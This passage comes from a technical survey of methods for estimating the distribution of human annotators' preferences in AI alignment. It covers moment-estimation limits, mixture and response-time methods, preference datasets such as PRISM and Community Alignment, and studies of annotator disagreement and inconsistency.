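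Therefore, no regular estimator of the share or the quantile can have an error of order 1/√n. An estimator is regular if tiny changes in the population don't alter how its errors behave. Consistent estimators may still exist, but they converge more slowly, and Escanciano expects them to be sensitive to details of the population that the analyst doesn't know.

This doesn't rule out the usual 1/√n rate for moments. If a share w of the weights rises by η, their average rises by only wη, so a small change in the data goes with a small change in the moment. When types have length one, each answer or linked pair of answers makes a bounded contribution to the estimators of Ge and colleagues, so the estimators' error shrinks like 1/√n for any fixed moment and dimension. The developer can estimate the mean and variance of utility at this rate, but generally not the share of people with utility below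 a given level.

If weights can have any length, even the average weight has zero Fisher information. Moving a share h/L of the population to a weight of length L raises the average by about h but changes no choice probability by more than h/L, which goes to zero as L grows. Fixing the length of the weights removes this problem.

The achievable error also depends on the questions asked. If annotators never err, a developer can estimate the share who prefer one output to another by asking everyone to make that exact comparison, with an error of order 1/√n. The information is zero when the comparisons vary continuously and few fall close to the one of interest, or when every answer is subject to random error.

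### Exact moments and noisy moments

On the sphere or a bounded interval, the full sequence of moments determines a distribution. But two clearly different distributions can have almost equal moments at every order, so an analyst who knows the moments only approximately may be unable to choose between them.

Suppose one population consists of m equal camps evenly spaced around a circle, and another consists of 2m such camps, where m is even. Each person's value is half the cosine of their angle. The first m − 1 moments of this value are equal in the two populations, and all later moments are at most 2^(−m), because every value lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Yet the distributions are 1/(2m) apart in Wasserstein distance. For m = 20, the distance is 0.025, while no moment differs by more than one millionth. Detecting a difference of that size in an average would take on the order of a trillion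 observations. If people could report their exact values, a handful of reports would usually be enough to tell the populations apart, since half the people in the second population have values that never occur in the first.

*Moments, Random Walks, and Limits for Spectrum Approximation* (Jin, Musco and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result with a related construction, in which the values are eigenvalues of networks made of cycles. For any ε up to 1/4, there are two distributions at least ε apart whose corresponding moments all agree to within a factor of 1 ± 16 · 2^(−1/(4ε)). When ε is 0.01, they agree to within one part in two million. Measuring more moments to the same relative precision doesn't help, because the result covers all of them.

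Chebyshev moments, the averages of T_j(x) instead of x^j, are much less sensitive to noise. Musco and colleagues prove that if the first k Chebyshev moments of two distributions on [−1, 1] differ by Δ₁, …, Δ_k, then

W₁ ≤ 36/k + √(Σ_j Δ_j²/j²).

Nothing in this bound grows exponentially. The errors can even be larger at high degrees than at low ones, because fine detail has little effect on how far mass must move. Exact ordinary moments contain the same information as exact Chebyshev moments, but converting estimated ordinary moments into Chebyshev moments multiplies their errors by large coefficients, such as the −1280 on x⁸ in T₁₀(x). It is therefore better to estimate the Chebyshev moments directly from the data.

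For types on a circle, Chebyshev moments are averages of harmonics, since T_j(cos α) = cos jα. With two linked error-free comparisons, an analyst can estimate the jth harmonic directly, with an error of order j/√n. Musco and colleagues' argument also works on the circle and gives a Wasserstein error of order 1/k + √(k/n). Choosing k near n^(1/3) makes this error of order n^(−1/3). It shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, but the bound holds for any type distribution, however irregular.

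### Which lower bounds are missing

Ge and colleagues prove upper bounds on the number of annotators but no lower bounds. Counting bits gives a lower bound for the first moment. Suppose a share a of the population has an unknown type v and all other types are spread evenly over the sphere. Whatever question the analyst asks, the probability of a yes is (1 + a)/2 or (1 − a)/2, so each answer provides at most about 0.72a² bits about v. In d dimensions there are exponentially many possible directions for v that are at least 60 degrees apart, so finding the right one takes a number of bits proportional to d. The average type is av, so an estimator of the average with error ε below a/2 would find the right direction. Taking a just above 2ε shows that any method needs on the order of d/ε² annotators, which matches the upper bound for M_1.

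The same argument works for M_2 with two random comparisons per person, if the hidden group is split equally between v and −v. It again gives a lower bound of order d/ε², which matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. The argument doesn't cover designs that choose each pair of questions based on earlier answers, because two nearly identical comparisons can be unusually informative once the analyst knows roughly where v lies.

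For higher moments, the argument still gives a lower bound of only d/ε², far below the known upper bounds. With d = 4,096, ε = 0.1 and two comparisons per person, the lower bound for M_4 is about 4 × 10⁵ annotators, ignoring its constant, while the corrected upper bound is 9 × 10¹⁴. Without a better lower bound, we can't tell whether estimating M_4 is impractical in high dimensions or whether the estimators are inefficient.

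Even if annotators state their types directly, the whole type distribution can be estimated only with limited accuracy. A hard case has 2n pairs of neighboring points on the sphere, with an equal share of the population at one point of each pair. A sample of n people leaves at least half the pairs unseen, and for those the analyst can only guess which point is occupied. When d is 4 or more, this forces a Wasserstein error of order n^(−1/(d−1)), so halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 500 times as many people. Two yes-or-no answers contain less information than a stated type, but none of these papers proves how much larger the error must then be. On the circle, the best possible error lies between n^(−1/2), the limit for stated types, and n^(−1/3), which the harmonic estimator achieves with error-free answers.

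## Experiments with simulated and human data

The paper by Ge and colleagues contains proofs but no experiments. Other researchers have tested related methods, which learn correlations between utilities, sort annotators into a few types or use response times. Most of these tests use simulated answers, and most of the human data concern sushi, films, jokes and money rather than AI outputs.

### Correlated tastes

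Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether knowing some of a person's preferences helps predict the rest. For each person they sampled six items, gave the model that person's ranking of four, and had it predict the choice between the other two. They trained the correlated probit model on pairs and on best-of-three choices, and compared it with a plain logit, which gives each item one score for everyone. On simulated data, the median accuracies were:

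| Average utilities | Correlations | Plain logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | all 1 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| all equal | random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| random | all 1 or −1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| random | random | 63% | 68% | 71% |

The 50 percent result is a worst case. When all averages are equal, every pair splits 50/50, so a model trained on pairs can only guess. When the averages differ, pairs contain information about correlations. If two films have similar average utilities but nearly everyone prefers the same one, people's utilities for them must rise and fall together. Pairs still don't identify the model, but with 100 items they provide only 98 fewer equations than the roughly 5,000 unknowns.

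The human data came from a sushi survey, a set of rated jokes, and film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues ran 16 tests with different subsets and item descriptions. These four are typical, except that the sushi result is the best of the 16 for the best-of-three probit:

| Data | Plain logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
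| MovieLens, most-rated films | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Netflix, most-rated films | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| Sushi that everyone ranked | 66% | 65% | 68% |

The probit trained on best-of-three choices beat the probit trained on pairs by 1 to 5 points in every test. But the probit trained on pairs was always worse than the plain logit, and the one trained on best-of-three choices matched the logit to the nearest point in 14 of the 16 tests. Most of the gain therefore comes from avoiding errors in estimating a covariance matrix that pairs can't determine. In simulations without correlations, the probit trained on pairs still estimated nonzero ones.

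Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gain over the logit to strong average effects in these datasets. If most people prefer one item to another, popularity alone predicts most choices. The fitted probit still had plausible correlations, such as 0.57 between the two *Kill Bill* films and −0.45 between *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation*.

Correlations mattered more for designing a sushi menu. The goal was to choose a fixed number of items to maximize the average utility of each person's favorite item on the menu. For a menu of one, every model chose fatty tuna. For a menu of two, the logit chose fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The best-of-three probit paired tuna with sea urchin, which divides people and tends to appeal to those who care less for tuna. (The paper calls the tuna "maguro" but translates it as fatty tuna, so it is unclear which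 it means.) With menus of two or three items, more people in the test group found their favorite on the probit's menu.

### Simulated users with hidden types

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) includes an early toy example. A mixture of two models, fitted to comparisons without annotator identifiers, recovered the overall distribution of outputs that two annotators favored. This distribution is easier to recover than the distribution of types, because it doesn't require knowing which preferences occur together in one person.

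Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO, their method for finding hidden types, on two simulated populations. EM-DPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The first population was simulated from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 training users answered 32 questions by drawing answers at random from one country's results. For example, 84 percent of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers, so a simulated Mexican gave that answer with probability 0.84. Averaged over the four countries, EM-DPO predicted 73.5 percent of choices correctly, compared with 73.0 percent for a single DPO model and 74.0 percent for separate models trained with each user's country known.

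EM-DPO did better on reward margins, which measure how strongly a model favors the chosen answer over the rejected one. Its margins even exceeded those of the models trained with known countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it found hidden structure within the countries, but the simulation contains none, since users from the same country differ only by chance. Larger margins without higher accuracy more likely mean that the models were overconfident.

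In the second population, each user had one of three personalities and chose the phrase that suited them best. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, and each made up 30 percent of users. Each user answered once, choosing from either two or three phrases.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
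| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

As the theory predicts, choices from two phrases revealed almost nothing about the opposed personalities. Scores slightly above 50 percent can arise by chance, because the evaluation uses whichever trained model suits each personality best. Choices from three phrases helped both opposed groups, but accuracy stayed 18 to 19 points below that of the models trained with known personalities. A choice from three also carries up to 1.58 bits, compared with 1 for a choice from two, so part of the gain may come from the extra information.

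Chidambaram and colleagues then combined the models into one that limits the largest loss in reward for any group. Compared with a single DPO model, this reduced the worst group's loss from 3.18 to 1.73 in the poll data and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality data.

### Mixtures fitted to longer rankings

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, fit a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, in which each hidden cluster has its own scores for ranking responses. They show that rankings of m responses cannot identify k clusters when m is less than 2k, unless the model has further structure. For example, in one population, half the people might rank four responses A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. In another, half might rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Rankings of any three responses look the same in both populations. Two comparisons by the same person would distinguish them, because people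 who prefer A to B also prefer C to D only in the first population.

In a simulation with three or four clusters, a mixture fitted to pairs assigned answers to clusters no better than random guessing, while longer rankings made it possible to recover the clusters. Real datasets often have short rankings, so Li and colleagues lengthen them with responses generated by a language model, which they assume everyone would rank last. This adds no information from the annotators. The proof that the longer rankings identify the clusters also relies on the probabilities of rankings in which a generated response beats an original one, but the constructed data never contain such rankings.

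MoPLEx still performed well on UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks four responses to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions. It matched 71 percent of rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 27 percent for EM-DPO and two similar methods. It also ordered 75 percent of pairs correctly, against 59 percent for EM-DPO. Without the generated responses it ordered 71 percent correctly, so most of its advantage over EM-DPO doesn't come from them.

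A second test used PERSONA, a dataset of comparisons by simulated users, with 12 profiles that differed in age, sex and race. MoPLEx matched 57 percent of single comparisons to the right profile. If the profiles were equally common and saw the same kinds of pairs, a method that used only the binary answer could guess one profile after a yes and another after a no, and would be right at most 2 times in 12, or 17 percent of the time. The higher accuracy suggests that the texts differed between profiles. These differences disappear when a developer assigns questions at random.

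### Response times

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tests its estimator of average weights on simulated annotators who answer once each. Their weights on four attributes follow a normal, uniform, beta or Laplace distribution. As the sample grows, the estimator's error keeps falling, while the error of a Bradley–Terry fit levels off above zero. The estimator does only moderately worse when it estimates the decision boundary from the data than when the boundary is known. However, the simulated answers come from the same drift-diffusion model that the estimator assumes, with one boundary shared by all annotators.

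The human data consist of 13,793 choices by 98 people, about 140 each, between a smaller reward today and a larger one after 1 to 365 days. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person and treated the average of the 98 weight vectors as the truth. They then estimated this average from up to 5,000 choices without using the participants' identities. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate was about 3.6 degrees from the average, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry estimate was about 6.5 degrees from it.

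Both errors are small, partly because there are only two attributes, the size of the reward and the delay. The target is also uncertain, because someone who almost never wavers gets a very long weight vector, which has a large influence on the average. The researchers excluded two people who always chose the same kind of option and whose fitted weights would have been infinite.

### What existing preference datasets offer

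Estimating a second moment from ordinary comparisons requires knowing which answers came from the same person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to the participant's pseudonymous identifier and profile.

The totals given earlier imply at least 230,000 linked pairs of answers in PRISM and 7 million in Community Alignment. Pairs from the same person overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of pairs from different people. If people answered without error and the questions were random, there would probably still be enough answers for a rough estimate of M_2 in ten dimensions.

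The larger problem is that PRISM participants start their own conversations, so the questions they ask may depend on their types, and weighting the answers can't correct for that. Participants also rate different items, which makes it hard to tell disagreement between people from differences between prompts.

Community Alignment is better in this respect. Zhang and colleagues report that at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. They also asked models for diverse responses, as in the test described earlier. But in a 4,096-dimensional embedding, the dataset has only 57 comparisons per dimension. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, so the linear model also requires the embedding to represent a quality such as warmth in the same direction in every language.

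Annotators in Community Alignment choose the best of four responses, and researchers often convert each choice into three pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, turns 3,144 choices into 9,432 pairs. Pairs from the same choice are not independent, for the reasons given earlier for choices from three options.

### Why annotators disagree

Linked answers reveal a type only if lasting preferences cause the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged the same pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The most common were:

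| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Disagreement about a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. The categories show what people disagreed about, and the linear model could represent attributes such as length and format. But the categories don't show that an annotator who chose the shorter response would do so again. The same person might also interpret an unclear request differently on different days.

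Pooled reward models don't reveal disagreement among annotators. *Diverging Preferences* reports that a Bradley–Terry model trained on every MultiPref annotation gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 66 percent when annotators disagreed and 67 percent when they agreed. A model that predicts a distribution of rewards distinguished the two cases better.

Strength labels predict agreement in HelpSteer3, but Khorasani and colleagues tested them only on pairs where all the remaining annotators preferred the same response, so we can learn little about contested pairs from this result.

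### Do people give the same answer twice?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of conversations in PRISM where the same person rated nearly identical prompts and responses. In 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent), the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Of these 136 pairs, 44 involved exactly the same text. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 (57 percent) as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real preference, and another 14 as preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The 57 percent applies only to these 44 inconsistent cases, not to PRISM as a whole.

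PluriHarms compared harm ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Ratings by the same person differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One person rated one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 and another 0.

More consistent annotators also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Part of this directional lean, mentioned earlier, may be an artifact of the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

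### Ties and lasting disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues work out which extra answers would distinguish between these causes. In their model, an annotator may prefer either output or have no preference, and an annotator with no preference picks at random when forced to choose. If a preference for the first output is coded as 1, no preference as 0 and a preference for the second as −1, three numbers describe a question: the average answer μ, the variance τ of people's personal averages, and the share α of answers that express no preference.

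Anonymous binary answers determine only μ. Every combination with

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

fits the same data. If 70 percent of answers favor the first output, μ is 0.4, so α can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 and τ can be as high as 0.84.

Asking the same people again identifies τ. If D_different is the chance that two people give different answers and D_same is the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions, then

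τ = 2(D_different − D_same).

Repeats can't distinguish a wavering preference from no preference, but offering "no preference" as an answer identifies α. The three 50/50 populations that Saravanan and colleagues use as examples show why both are necessary:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
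| Two fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues classified questions as needing noise reduction, personalization or further inquiry. With 512 single answers per question, up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with a "no preference" option were enough to identify all three cases reliably. With the same gaps between cases, their proof requires about 36,000 single answers, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 answers with the extra option to guarantee 95 percent confidence for just one question. Both the simulations and the proof assume that people make independent errors and break ties fairly.

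### How unstable answers distort the second moment

If the analyst uses the formulas for error-free answers, random answers shrink the estimates of M_1 and M_2, but the effect on the variance depends on who gives them. If each answer independently has a probability w of being a coin flip, the estimate of M_1 is multiplied by 1 − w and that of M_2 by (1 − w)². If a share w of people always answer at random, both are multiplied by 1 − w.

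In the concision and warmth example, everyone likes concision equally and people disagree only about warmth. With w = 20 percent, the estimated variances of the two weights are:

| Random answers | Variance for concision | Variance for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.27 |
| Spread evenly over all annotators | 0 | 0.17 |
| All from the same 20 percent of annotators | 0.10 | 0.23 |

When everyone is sometimes careless, the analyst underestimates real disagreement. When a few people are always careless, the analyst also finds disagreement about concision where there is none. Rescaling M_2 so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and M_1 to match, corrects the first problem but not the second.

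The analyst can estimate how much response errors shrink the estimates by asking people the same question twice. If people give the same answer both times with probability a, and errors are equally likely on every question, M_2 is multiplied by 2a − 1. The small retest mentioned earlier, in which people repeated 68 percent of their choices, would imply a multiplier of only 0.36. One repeat per person isn't enough to tell whether everyone wavers sometimes or a few people waver all the time. To find out, the analyst needs to repeat several questions to each person and check whether the reversals come mostly from the same people.

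A passing mood has the opposite effect. Someone who is impatient today may favor concise responses in all of today's answers, and the analyst will mistake the mood for a lasting taste. Linking answers from different days avoids this if moods on different days are unrelated. The difference between the same-day and different-day estimates of M_2 then shows how much of the apparent spread is temporary.

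Repeating a comparison doesn't detect errors that a person makes consistently. Someone with no preference may always pick the longer response, which looks like a preference for length. Offering "no preference" as an answer can reduce this problem. Swapping the order of the responses on the second occasion reveals a habit of picking whichever comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people can also apply different meanings of a word consistently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would repeat their answers, so finding the difference requires other methods, such as asking how they understood the question.
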